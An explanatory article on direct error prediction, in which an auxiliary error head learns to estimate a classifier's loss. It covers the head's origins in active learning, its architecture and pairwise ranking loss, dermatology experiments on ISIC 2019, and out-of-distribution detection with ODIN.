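# Direct error prediction: training a classifier to estimate its own mistakes, and using the estimate to detect distribution shift and judge confidence

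## What is direct error prediction?

Direct error prediction (DEP) is a machine-learning technique for estimating how wrong a classifier will be on an input when the correct answer is not available. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. DEP adds a small second network, the error head, which takes the classifier's internal features as input and outputs a single number, the predicted loss. (Papers also call this network a loss estimator, a loss predictor or a loss prediction module.) A group around Jayaraman Thiagarajan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Vivek Narayanaswamy at Arizona State University developed the technique in 2020 and 2021. They proposed using the predicted loss to detect when incoming data have drifted away from the training data and to judge how far to trust an individual answer.

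Such a number would help in skin cancer diagnosis, for example. In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a public challenge with 25,331 training images of skin lesions in eight diagnostic categories. The test set held 8,238 images, and according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 of them belonged to an "unknown" category absent from the training set. A plain classifier with eight outputs has no output for "none of these". It divides 100% of its probability among the eight categories, and it may put nearly all of it on one. Combalia and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, found that the 25 best entries classified 47.1% of the images from untrained categories as malignant. In a clinic, that would lead to many needless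 biopsies. Earlier studies had found AI more accurate than expert dermatologists, but Combalia and colleagues point out that those studies did not adequately test images of this kind.

### Loss and risk

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a three-class classifier gives a lesion scores of 4 for nevus (an ordinary mole), 1 for melanoma and 0 for basal cell carcinoma. The probabilities are then 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The highest, 93.6%, is the softmax confidence. Because of the exponential, modest gaps between scores become large gaps between probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) notes that evenly spread probabilities are uncommon even for inputs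 from outside the training data.

A loss is the penalty for one prediction. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true class. If the lesion above is a nevus, the loss is −ln(0.936), or about 0.07. If it is a melanoma, the loss is −ln(0.047), or about 3.06. The image and the classifier's output are the same in both cases.

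One image can therefore go with more than one loss, and the natural thing to estimate is an average. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, define the pointwise risk of a classifier *f* at an input *x* as

R(f, x) = E[ ℓ(Y, f(x)) | X = x ],

the loss ℓ averaged over the labels Y that this input could have. Say that 70% of lesions that look exactly like this one are nevi and 30% are melanomas. The pointwise risk is 0.7 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 3.07, or about 0.97.

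About 0.61 of that 0.97 is aleatoric uncertainty, which is unavoidable. Even a perfect classifier, which would output 70% and 30%, would have this much risk because the picture alone does not determine the diagnosis. The remaining 0.36 is epistemic uncertainty, error that more data or a better model could remove. Lahlou and colleagues call it the excess risk. An error head is trained to predict the total of 0.97, without separating the two parts.

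A classifier's generalisation error is its pointwise risk averaged over all the inputs it will receive. (Some papers on error prediction also use the term for the risk at a single input.) Loss on the training images is a poor guide to this average, because training has adjusted the classifier to those images. The usual remedy is to measure the loss on held-out data, which are labelled examples not used to fit the classifier.

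### Predicting the loss when the label is missing

Computing a classifier's loss requires the true label, which is usually unavailable after deployment. A clinic, for example, would use a classifier when it doesn't yet have the biopsy result. During training, every image has a label, so the training program can compute the classifier's loss on each image and train a second network, the error head, to predict that loss from the image. After training, the error head can estimate the loss on a new image without its label.

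*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) defines this problem formally for classifiers with two classes. A loss predictor is a function that estimates the loss ℓ(y, p(x)) of a classifier *p* without seeing the label *y*, and its quality is measured by the average squared difference between the estimate and the real loss. Every classifier already provides one such estimate, the entropy of its output, which is the average loss it would have if its probabilities were correct. For the lesion above, this estimate is about 0.27, far below the true risk of 0.97, because the classifier gives melanoma a probability of 4.7% when the real frequency is 30%.

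An error head is useful only if it improves on the estimate already available from the classifier's output. It might do so by using more information. Gollakota and colleagues rank loss predictors by how much information they use, from least to most: the classifier's output alone, the output and the input, or both of these plus a further representation of the input. That representation can come from an outside source, such as another model or a doctor's notes, or from features the classifier computes internally. DEP uses the classifier's own features. Two lesions can both receive a softmax confidence of 93.6% while their features differ. If one pattern of features was associated with high losses in training, the head can learn to predict a higher loss for the lesion with that pattern.

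The standard training objective, though, compares pairs of examples and rewards the head for ordering them correctly, so the head's output is usually not in the units of the loss. A head that works well will rank the ambiguous lesion above a clear one, but its output for the ambiguous lesion may not be near 0.97.

This matters for judging a head because order and scale are separate qualities. Calibration concerns scale, or how closely a stated number matches what actually happens. Of all the predictions made with 90% confidence, for example, about 90% should be right. A common summary, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) reports a value of 0.022 for its lesion classifier, a gap of about two percentage points.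 The test images were held out from HAM10000, the same collection that supplied the training images, so the figure may not hold for photographs from another clinic. For a predicted loss, calibration would mean that images with a predicted loss of 0.5 have an average loss of 0.5.

The usual measure of order is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose a classifier makes two mistakes, with predicted losses of 0.9 and 0.4, and gets three images right, with predicted losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The mistake has the higher predicted loss in five of the six possible pairs of a mistake and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 83%. Multiplying every predicted loss by ten would not change the AUROC, but it would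 make the predictions badly calibrated.

### Distribution shift and three detection tasks

The lesions in the "unknown" category are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. *Robustness quantification* (2025) gives another example, a classifier trained on medical data from one hospital and used in another. The paper says that people often ignore the problem by tacitly assuming that the two distributions are equal.

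In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. For example, a new camera might give images a bluer tint without changing any lesion's diagnosis. In a concept shift, the correct labels for given inputs change, as they would if pathologists changed the criteria for distinguishing an atypical mole from an early melanoma. A pure concept shift does not change the images, so no method that takes only unlabelled images as input, including an error head, can detect it.

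Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the existing definition of concept shift fails when the training data and the new data contain different kinds of input. Deciding whether the correct label for an input has changed requires knowing its label under the training distribution, and a kind of image that never occurred there has no such label.

"Detecting a shift" can also refer to several tasks, which differ in what the detector has to evaluate. Papers on error prediction do not always distinguish between them.

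| Task | What the detector judges | Positive case | Example with skin lesions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misclassification detection | one prediction | the predicted class is wrong | a melanoma from the training clinic that the classifier labels a nevus |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | one input | the input comes from outside the training distribution | a microscope slide of bowel tissue among skin photographs |
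| Shift detection on a stream | a batch of inputs | the batch as a whole follows a different distribution | a month of images in which the share of nevi goes from 67% to 99% |

A detector can be good at predicting errors and bad at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, or the reverse. A melanoma that closely resembles a mole is likely to be misclassified, even though it is an ordinary member of the training distribution. A typical mole photographed with an unfamiliar camera is out of distribution, but the classifier may still label it correctly.

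The figures in the last row of the table are real. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that nevi (moles) make up 67% of one public lesion collection with 10,015 images, 34% of another with 12,413 and 99% of a third with 4,365. If a classifier were trained on the first collection and then given the third, almost every image would show an ordinary mole. Only the proportions would look wrong, and a detector that examines images one at a time cannot measure proportions. The classifier might even make fewer mistakes on the third collection, if it recognises nevi best. A good error head should then output lower numbers on average, even though the distribution has clearly shifted.

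The simplest detector for single inputs is the softmax confidence, which needs no extra head. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* used it to detect both misclassified and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, after finding that the top probability tends to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong predictions or OOD inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and judged that the baseline was still not trivial to beat five years later. Some evaluations avoid OOD detection by excluding unfamiliar inputs. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* tested its system on the ISIC 2019 images but removed the "unknown" lesions because the system covers only the eight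 training categories, which left 6,191 of the 8,238 test images.

### From active learning to "direct error prediction"

The error head began as a tool for active learning, in which a model helps choose which unlabelled examples people should label next with a limited labelling budget. In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) wanted a way to choose examples that would work for any task. They observed that a deep network learns by minimising a single loss, whatever its task. If a small module could predict that loss, the examples with the highest predicted loss would be the ones worth labelling.

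In Yoo and Kweon's procedure, annotators first label 1,000 randomly chosen examples. The network and the module train together on these, the module scores unlabelled examples, annotators label the 1,000 with the highest predicted loss, and the cycle repeats. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Yoo and Kweon scored a random 10,000 images per round instead of the whole pool, because the top 1,000 from a very large pool tend to overlap in content. They reported better results than earlier selection methods on image classification, object detection and human pose estimation. This use of predicted loss is fairly tolerant of errors, because the module has to pick a useful batch and a bad score for any one image has little effect.

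In *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (2020), Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues used the idea for a different purpose, to find which parts of an input drive a model's answer. Their method, PRoFILE, masks one feature at a time and measures that feature's importance by the resulting rise in predicted loss. They wanted the explanations to remain reliable on unfamiliar data, so they also ran the error head on shifted images and reported that its average output rose as image corruption grew more severe. The claim that an error head can detect distribution shift goes back to this work.

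In *Loss Estimators Improve Model Generalization*, Narayanaswamy, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2021) next trained a classifier and an error head together on the ISIC 2019 images of skin lesions. They described the head's target as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. As the title suggests, most of their evidence is about the classifier. Their OOD tests compared a classifier trained beside an error head with one trained alone. For the detection score, they used ODIN, a separate detector that works from a classifier's softmax probabilities, rather than the head's own output.

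The name comes up in *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2021). A counterfactual here is an edited version of an image that changes the classifier's answer, such as a face altered just enough to count as smiling. Their generator, DISC, uses the error head to discourage edits that no longer look like real data, and they call this use of a jointly trained loss predictor "direct error prediction". They also restate the case for it more strongly, citing the PRoFILE work as finding that such a predictor detects distribution shifts effectively and gives accurate uncertainty estimates for a given sample. The PRoFILE work includes experiments on shift, but for uncertainty on single inputs it mostly relies on the active-learning literature, where the test is whether the chosen examples improve the model.

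Direct error prediction (DEP) differs from the similarly named direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP). In DEUP, Lahlou and colleagues train a separate error predictor on a classifier's out-of-sample errors, then subtract an estimate of the label noise. DEP trains its error-prediction head together with the classifier and does not subtract label noise, so its output combines uncertainty from what the classifier has failed to learn with uncertainty that remains because the image doesn't determine the label.

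## How is the error head built and trained?

Nearly all error heads follow the module that Yoo and Kweon built for active learning. DEP uses most of that module's design, including its training objective.

### From feature maps to a single number

An image classifier processes a picture in stages. For CIFAR-10, Yoo and Kweon used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. Most of its layers form four blocks, and each block outputs a stack of feature maps, each a grid of numbers recording how strongly one visual pattern appears at each position in the image. Early blocks tend to detect edges and textures, while later ones tend to detect parts of objects.

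The head connects to each of the four blocks and performs the same three operations at each:

1. It averages every feature map over all positions, which leaves one number per map (global average pooling).
2. It feeds those averages into a linear layer, which computes 128 different weighted sums of them.
3. It replaces any negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU.

The head then joins the four lists of 128 numbers end to end and takes a final weighted sum of all 512, which is the predicted loss. No ReLU follows this sum, so the predicted loss can be negative, unlike a real cross-entropy.

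The blocks of a standard ResNet-18 output 64, 128, 256 and 512 feature maps, so a head like this has about 124,000 adjustable weights, compared with roughly 11 million in the classifier. Yoo and Kweon also tried deeper and wider heads and saw little change in performance.

The DEP papers reuse this layout with small variations. One of them, *Using Deep Image Priors to Generate Counterfactual Explanations* (Narayanaswamy, Thiagarajan and Spanias, 2020), came between PRoFILE and DISC and used an error head to keep edited images of skin lesions realistic. The table lists the main image experiments. Its last two columns give the weight λ and the margin γ, two settings of the training objective that the following pages explain.

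| Work | Classifier | Where the head connects | Units per connection | λ | γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yoo and Kweon, active learning | ResNet-18 | four blocks | 128 | 1 | 1 |
| Thiagarajan and colleagues, PRoFILE | ResNet-18 | four blocks | 128 | not given | not given |
| Narayanaswamy and colleagues, edited lesion images | ResNet-18 | four blocks | 128 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Narayanaswamy and colleagues, lesion classification | VGG-16 | convolutional layers 4, 7, 10 and 13 | 128 | 0.5 | not given |
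| Thiagarajan and colleagues, DISC | ResNet-18 | four blocks | 128 | 0.5 | 1 |

For smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or tables of numbers, the PRoFILE experiments used 16 units per connection.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Rank for Active Learning*, connected the head only to the last block and found that this ranked images slightly better than reading several layers. Shukla and Ahmed, in *A Mathematical Analysis of Learning Loss for Active Learning in Regression*, object to the pooling step because averaging a feature map discards where in the image a pattern occurred. Position matters for their task, human pose estimation, in which a network has to locate elbows and knees. They replaced most of the pooling with convolutions, which preserve position. Their experiments don't address whether position matters as much for predicting a classifier's loss.

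### One objective for two networks

Each training step starts with a batch of labelled images, 128 of them in Yoo and Kweon's CIFAR-10 experiment. The training program computes the classifier's real loss on every image, and the head outputs a predicted loss for each. A second loss function, the head loss, measures how badly the predicted losses match the real ones. The program adds the two together:

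L_total = L_classifier + λ · L_head

The coefficient λ sets how much the head's loss counts relative to the classifier's. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights of both networks in small steps to reduce the total loss. Since the head takes its input from the classifier's features, reducing the head loss also changes those features, and the DEP papers came to treat that as a benefit in its own right. Yoo and Kweon stopped the head loss from changing the classifier after 120 of the 200 passes through the data.

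The values of λ in the table may not be comparable. Yoo and Kweon average the head loss over pairs of images. The DEP papers give the loss as a sum over pairs but do not specify which pairs it includes, so anyone rebuilding the method has to guess. A batch of 128 images can be split into 64 non-overlapping pairs, but it contains 8,128 pairs in total. If the classifier loss is an average over the batch, as is usual, then a weight of 0.5 on a sum over 64 pairs has the same effect as a weight of 32 on their average.

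The right weight also depends on the scale of the classifier's loss. In pose estimation, the real loss falls to around 0.001 after a few passes, so Yoo and Kweon had to reduce λ from 1 to 0.0001.

The head's target also depends on whether the loss includes class weights. In their lesion classification study, Narayanaswamy and colleagues used a weighted cross-entropy, which multiplies the loss on rare lesion types to compensate for their small numbers. They define the head's target as the loss that trains the classifier. If the target includes those weights, a rare dermatofibroma and a common nevus can have different targets even when the classifier gives the true class a probability of 50% in both cases. The head would then learn to rank the dermatofibroma higher, although the classifier was equally unsure about both.

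### Why squared error failed

The obvious loss for training the head is the squared error, (ŝ − s)², where s is the real loss on an image and ŝ the predicted one. Its theoretical advantage is that the average squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average loss, so the objective encourages the head to approximate the pointwise risk, as *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) points out. For the ambiguous lesion described earlier, the head would be trained to predict 0.97.

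Yoo and Kweon tried training the head with squared error, but active learning with it worked worse than the methods they were trying to beat. They blame drift in the target, which is the classifier's loss. An untrained classifier that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, on every image. By the end of training, most of its losses on the training images are close to zero. A head can reduce its squared error a good deal by following this general decline, without learning which images are harder. Their published comparison is flawed because it also changed λ, which was 0.1 for the squared-error head and 1 for the other head.

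Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe the failure differently. On skin lesions, their squared-error head gave about the same average value for every image and did not generalise to new ones. This is compatible with Yoo and Kweon's account. If a head outputs one number for all images, the average loss minimises squared error, and a changing average is much easier to follow than thousands of individual losses.

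Li and colleagues argue that squared error would be the wrong objective even without drift, because active learning only requires a ranking. For example, if four images have real losses of 0.05, 0.20, 1.10 and 2.30, a head that outputs 0.91 for all of them has a mean squared error of about 0.8, while a head that outputs 4, 5, 6 and 7 has a mean squared error of about 21. The first head provides no ranking because its outputs are identical. The second head's outputs are useless as loss estimates, but they rank the images correctly and so can be used to choose which ones to label.

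If drift is the problem, squared error should work once the classifier stops changing, and later work suggests that it does. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024) and *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024) describe training an error head on a classifier with fixed weights. The first presents squared error as the basic objective, then adds a pairwise version that ignores scale. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* uses squared error even in joint training. The early failures may therefore have had more to do with a small head following a classifier that was changing quickly than with squared error itself.

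The argument from ranking, however, depends on how the predicted loss is used. It fits active learning and PRoFILE, which only has to rank features. It fits less well when someone reads the predicted loss as an amount of error. The DEP papers read it that way but kept an objective designed for ranking.

With squared error, the program also has to treat the real loss as a fixed number when it adjusts the head. Otherwise training could close the gap between s and ŝ by making the classifier's loss match the prediction. The ranking loss avoids this problem because it uses the real losses only to determine which of two is larger.

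### The pairwise ranking loss

Take two images, i and j, from the same batch. Suppose the real loss sᵢ is larger than sⱼ. The ranking loss requires the predicted loss ŝᵢ to exceed ŝⱼ by at least a margin γ. If the difference is smaller than that, the shortfall, γ − (ŝᵢ − ŝⱼ), is the penalty. If sⱼ is the larger real loss, the two predictions swap roles and the shortfall is γ + (ŝᵢ − ŝⱼ). A single formula covers both cases:

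penalty(i, j) = max(0, −I · (ŝᵢ − ŝⱼ) + γ)

The indicator I is +1 if sᵢ > sⱼ and −1 otherwise. The DEP papers call this loss contrastive, though it is unrelated to contrastive learning of image representations.

The margin γ is essential, although several of the papers describe it as optional. A head that outputs the same number for every image incurs no penalty when γ = 0, but a penalty of 1 on every pair when γ = 1. Narayanaswamy and colleagues saw this collapse to a constant output when they used squared error.

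Suppose the head predicts 0.4, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.2 for the four images, whose real losses are 0.05, 0.20, 1.10 and 2.30. In the table below, the gap for a pair of images is the prediction for the one with the larger real loss minus the prediction for the other. With a margin of 1, the penalty is 1 minus the gap, or zero if the gap exceeds 1.

| Pair | Gap between predictions | Penalty | Effect on the predictions |
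| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 | 1.3 | 1 down, 2 up |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 down, 3 up |
| 1 and 4 | 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8 | 0 | none |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 down, 3 up |
| 2 and 4 | 2.2 − 0.1 = 2.1 | 0 | none |
| 3 and 4 | 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3 | 0 | none |

The six penalties sum to 2.0. Only images 1 and 2 are in the wrong order. Images 1 and 3 are in the right order, as are images 2 and 3, but the predictions in each pair are too close together, so both pairs are still penalized.

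Yoo and Kweon split each batch into separate pairs, so that each image appears once, rather than using all six pairs. If images 1 and 2 form one pair and images 3 and 4 the other, the penalties are 1.3 and 0, and the head loss is their average, 0.65. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the network, pushes the prediction for image 1 down and the one for image 2 up, and doesn't push the other two either way.

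Using all six pairs changes the outcome. Image 1 is in two penalised pairs that both lower its prediction, and image 3 is in two that both raise its prediction. Image 2's prediction doesn't change, even though the image is part of the only real mistake in the batch, because the pair with image 1 raises it and the pair with image 3 lowers it by the same amount. Image 3 gets one of the two largest adjustments, although its prediction of 0.9 was already close to its real loss of 1.10.

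Training changes the head's predictions by adjusting its weights, and Shukla and Ahmed worked out how the weights in the last layer change. For every penalised pair of images, these weights move along θᵢ − θⱼ, where θᵢ and θⱼ are the layer's inputs for the two images. In their example the inputs are (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and the weights are (0, 3, 0), which gives predictions of 6 and 3. If the first image has the smaller loss, the penalty is 3 + 1 = 4, and the gradient is (0, 1, 0). Training therefore changes only the second weight, because the images differ only in the second feature. It keeps reducing that weight until it is negative enough to put the predictions in the right order with a sufficient gap. Over many pairs, the last layer comes to emphasise the features that separate high-loss images from low-loss ones.

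### A zero where there should be a minus one

The PRoFILE paper and the 2020 paper on edited lesion images print a different formula, in which the indicator is 0 instead of −1 when sᵢ is not the larger loss. In that case the penalty is max(0, 0 + γ), which equals γ whatever the head outputs, so its gradient is zero.

If each pair occurs once and in random order, about half of the pairs then have no effect on training. In the batch above, both pairs, (1, 2) and (3, 4), happen to list the smaller real loss first. Each therefore has a penalty of exactly 1, and the head learns nothing from the batch, even though it predicts the wrong order for images 1 and 2.

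The zero does less harm if every pair occurs in both orders, because the copy with the larger loss first still has the correct gradient. The total over the example's twelve ordered pairs is then 8.0, compared with 4.0 for the correct formula, and the gradient has the same direction as the correct one but half its size.

A misprint seems the more likely explanation. The PRoFILE paper aims to preserve the sign of the difference between losses, which the printed formula does in only half the cases, and −1 appears in both of the group's 2021 papers. But it's hard to be certain without code. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, reports that no implementation of DISC was available, so its error head had to follow the written description.

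### What the ranking loss discards

The ranking loss doesn't determine the overall level of the outputs, because adding 100 to every predicted loss would leave every penalty unchanged. The margin mostly determines their spread. Doubling all four predictions in the example, to 0.8, 0.2, 1.8 and 4.4, reduces the total penalty from 2.0 to 1.6, even though the order is just as wrong and three of the four predictions are further from the real loss. The pose estimation experiment is the extreme case, because the real losses are around 0.001 but the margin is 1. Converting such outputs into amounts of error takes a separate step after training.

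The ranking loss also discards the size of the differences between real losses. Shukla and Ahmed show this with three images of people whose real losses are 0.45, 0.47 and 2.87. Their head predicted 1.48, 1.51 and 1.63. The predicted gap between the first two images is about right, but the gap between the first and third is far too small. Yet with a margin of 1, the penalty is 0.97 for the first gap and 0.85 for the second. The loss pushes both pairs of predictions apart with gradients of equal size until each gap reaches 1.

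Shukla and Ahmed fitted a curve to the losses of a trained pose network and calculated that two random images have losses within 0.02 of each other 9% of the time, and within 0.1 of each other 44% of the time. They conclude that up to 10% to 43% of the updates to a well-trained head are noise. The upper figure is generous, because a difference of 0.1 is large when the average loss under their curve is only about 0.26. Even at the lower figure, roughly one update in ten separates images that the head should leave together.

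### Variants of the objective

Shukla and Ahmed's remedy, LearningLoss++, replaces the yes-or-no comparison with a comparison of proportions. For each pair, it computes the first image's share of the real loss and the corresponding share according to the predictions:

pᵢ = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

qᵢ = e^ŝᵢ / (e^ŝᵢ + e^ŝⱼ)

The head loss is the KL divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero only when they are equal. The weights still move along θᵢ − θⱼ, but the step is now proportional to qᵢ − pᵢ, and no margin is needed. For losses of 0.45 and 0.47, that factor is about 0.003. For 0.45 and 2.87, it is about 0.33, roughly a hundred times as large.

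The two shares are equal when the difference between the predictions equals the logarithm of the ratio between the real losses. A LearningLoss++ head therefore learns relative sizes as well as order. Its predictions should be 0.04 apart for the images with losses of 0.45 and 0.47, and about 1.85 apart for those with losses of 0.45 and 2.87. The overall level of the predictions is still arbitrary. Spacing predictions by ratio could cause trouble in classification, where many training losses end up close to zero, because a pair with losses of 0.001 and 0.01 would get the same spacing as one with 0.1 and 1. Shukla and Ahmed developed the method for regression and tested it only on pose estimation.

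In one test, the pose network had trained on one set of sports photographs and the head had to predict its losses on a related but different set. The correlation between predicted and real loss was 0.51 with LearningLoss++ and 0.37 with the original ranking loss. LearningLoss++ also found harder images early on, as shown by the network's lower accuracy on them. In the first round on the sports photographs, the network located 25% of joints correctly in the images chosen by LearningLoss++, 30.5% in those chosen by the original method, and 21% in those chosen with the convolutional head. After five rounds, however, all three gave a test accuracy of 84.0% to 84.2% on the sports data, no real improvement on the 84.1% from picking images at random.

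Li and colleagues instead relied entirely on ranking. They point out that splitting a batch into separate pairs ignores most of the information in it, since each image is compared with only one other. Their listwise version compares the whole batch at once using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each loss and each prediction with its position in its own sorted list and measures how closely the two sets of positions agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the four-image example, the real losses have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and the predictions have ranks 2, 1, 3, 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8.

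Ranks can't be used directly as a training objective because a tiny change in a prediction usually leaves its rank the same, so the gradient is zero. Li and colleagues instead used a sorter, a separate neural network that takes a list of numbers and outputs approximate ranks that change smoothly. They trained it beforehand on lists of random numbers and fixed its weights. The head loss is the squared error between the sorter's ranks and the true ranks. They also kept the head loss from altering the classifier, which removes the need to choose λ.

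On CIFAR-10, the listwise head reached a rank correlation of 0.977 on test images in the final round, compared with 0.971 for Yoo and Kweon's head. A listwise head connected to all the blocks scored 0.975. The listwise head's advantage was larger in the early rounds, when few images were labelled, but by the final round the choice of ranking objective made very little difference.

Dropout calibration, which Thiagarajan and colleagues proposed in the PRoFILE paper as an alternative to ranking, keeps the head's output in the units of the loss. Dropout is a technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. If the program runs the same labelled image through the classifier several times with different units off, it gets a slightly different loss each time. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of these losses define an interval from μ − σ to μ + σ. The head receives the classifier's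 features averaged over all the runs, and its loss is

max(0, ŝ − (μ + σ) + ξ) + max(0, (μ − σ) − ŝ + ξ),

where ξ is an optional margin. With ξ = 0, the penalty is the distance from the prediction to the interval, and any prediction inside the interval is free. If the runs give a mean loss of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the head can predict anything from 0.8 to 1.4 without penalty, and a prediction of 0.5 costs 0.3. The objective is therefore more lenient on images where the classifier's loss is unstable. A positive ξ narrows the interval from both sides, and if it is larger than σ, no prediction is free.

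Like the target for squared error, the interval still changes as the classifier learns, and every training step needs several passes through the classifier. Thiagarajan and colleagues found that the two objectives were about equally good at identifying important features. The group's three later papers all used the ranking loss.

### How well did the original head work?

Yoo and Kweon's experiments are still the most direct early test of whether such a head can rank losses. They compared their method with three others for choosing images to label. Entropy picks the images on which the classifier's probabilities are most evenly spread, core-set picks images that together cover the range of the data, and the third picks at random. The table gives the main network's performance after the last round of labelling, averaged over five trials for classification and three for the other tasks. The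 last column gives what they call ranking accuracy, the share of pairs of test images that the head puts in the right order. Guessing would give 50%, and the four-image example above would score five out of six, or 83%.

| Task and measure | Error head | Entropy | Core-set | Random | Ranking accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification (CIFAR-10), accuracy | 91.01% | 90.59% | 90.10% | 87.64% | 90.74% |
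| Object detection (PASCAL VOC), mean average precision | 73.38% | 72.22% | 71.71% | 71.17% | about 70% |
| Pose estimation (MPII), joints located correctly | 80.46% | 78.99% | 79.85% | 78.62% | about 75% |

The head helped least in classification, although it ranked losses best there. It beat entropy by 0.42 percentage points, which Yoo and Kweon call marginal. Entropy is already a good guide to a classifier's loss. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and got 90.45% with Yoo and Kweon's method, 90.64% with entropy, and 90.95% with their own listwise version. In classifying photographs of faces as male or female, entropy beat both versions, with 92.25% against 91.76% for the listwise head and 91.11% for the original.

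The head had a clearer advantage in pose estimation. Entropy is a makeshift measure there because the network outputs maps of likely joint positions, not class probabilities. On 2,000 test poses from the same image collection as the training data, predicted loss had a correlation of 0.68 with real loss, compared with 0.45 for entropy. Shukla and Ahmed measured a correlation of only 0.37 for the same ranking objective, but they tested on sports photographs unlike their network's training images. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the datasets and the amount of training data, so the change of photographs may explain only part of the difference.

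## Should the error head be trained with the classifier or after it?

By the end of training, a classifier's losses are far lower on its training images than on new ones. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) reports a typical case. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the network classified 95.56% of its training images correctly but only 65.96% of held-out images. An error head trained on those training images would therefore learn from a classifier that is wrong about once in 23 images, when in use the classifier will be wrong about once in three.

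The ranking loss uses only the order of the classifier's losses, not their size, so this shrinkage does not directly harm it. But once the classifier assigns the true class a probability of 99.9% on one training image and 99.8% on another, the order of the two losses carries little information. Held-out errors are more realistic targets, but collecting them uses labelled images that could have trained the classifier.

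Joint training also lets the head's loss change the classifier's features, which might improve them. Deciding when to train the head therefore involves choosing both whether its loss may alter the classifier and which images supply the losses it learns from. The main methods combine these two choices differently.

| Method | Does the head's loss alter the classifier? | Images that supply the losses |
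| --- | --- | --- |
| Yoo and Kweon | yes, for 120 of 200 passes | training images |
| Narayanaswamy and colleagues (DEP) | yes | training images |
| *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* | no | training images |
| Corbière and colleagues (ConfidNet) | no | training images |
| Lahlou and colleagues (DEUP) | no | images the classifier did not train on |

### The dermatology study

The main evidence that an error head can improve the classifier comes from the skin-lesion study by Narayanaswamy and colleagues. They took a VGG-16, a 16-layer network pretrained to classify the everyday photographs in ImageNet, and trained it on the ISIC 2019 images for 50 passes, once alone and once with an error head. Both versions compensated for rare diagnoses by sampling them more often and weighting the loss. Each of the three trials used 90% of the images for training and 10% for scoring.

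Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers for each of the eight diagnoses, so a rare diagnosis counts as much as nevi. Adding the head raised it from 73.1% (±0.6) to 77.9% (±1.5). The head helped on scarce diagnoses, such as dermatofibroma and actinic keratosis, and on the more plentiful nevi and melanomas. Narayanaswamy and colleagues also report that it allowed a higher learning rate, which made training faster.

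The gap of 4.8 points is several times the spread between trials. They attribute it to regularisation, meaning that the extra objective stops the classifier from fitting its training images too closely. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether the extra task has to be error prediction, because they didn't test any others. Guessing how far an image has been rotated, for example, might regularise the classifier just as well.

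For the OOD tests, they trained both versions again on only five diagnoses: melanoma, nevus, basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis and dermatofibroma. Of the 21,826 images with these diagnoses, they again held out 10% from training to use as the familiar images. The detector was ODIN, which computes a modified softmax confidence in two steps.

The first step divides the classifier's raw scores F by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

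S(x, T) = max over classes c of exp(F_c(x)/T) / Σₖ exp(F_k(x)/T)

With T = 1, S is the ordinary softmax confidence. For the lesion with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, S is 93.6% at T = 1 and 41.5% at T = 10. At high temperatures, S depends almost entirely on how far the top raw score is above the average raw score, so two images with ordinary softmax confidences near 100% can get clearly different values of S.

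The second step changes every pixel by a small amount η in the direction that raises S:

x̂ = x − η · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x, T))

This is meant to raise the confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. ODIN then computes S for the altered image and labels the image familiar if S exceeds a threshold.

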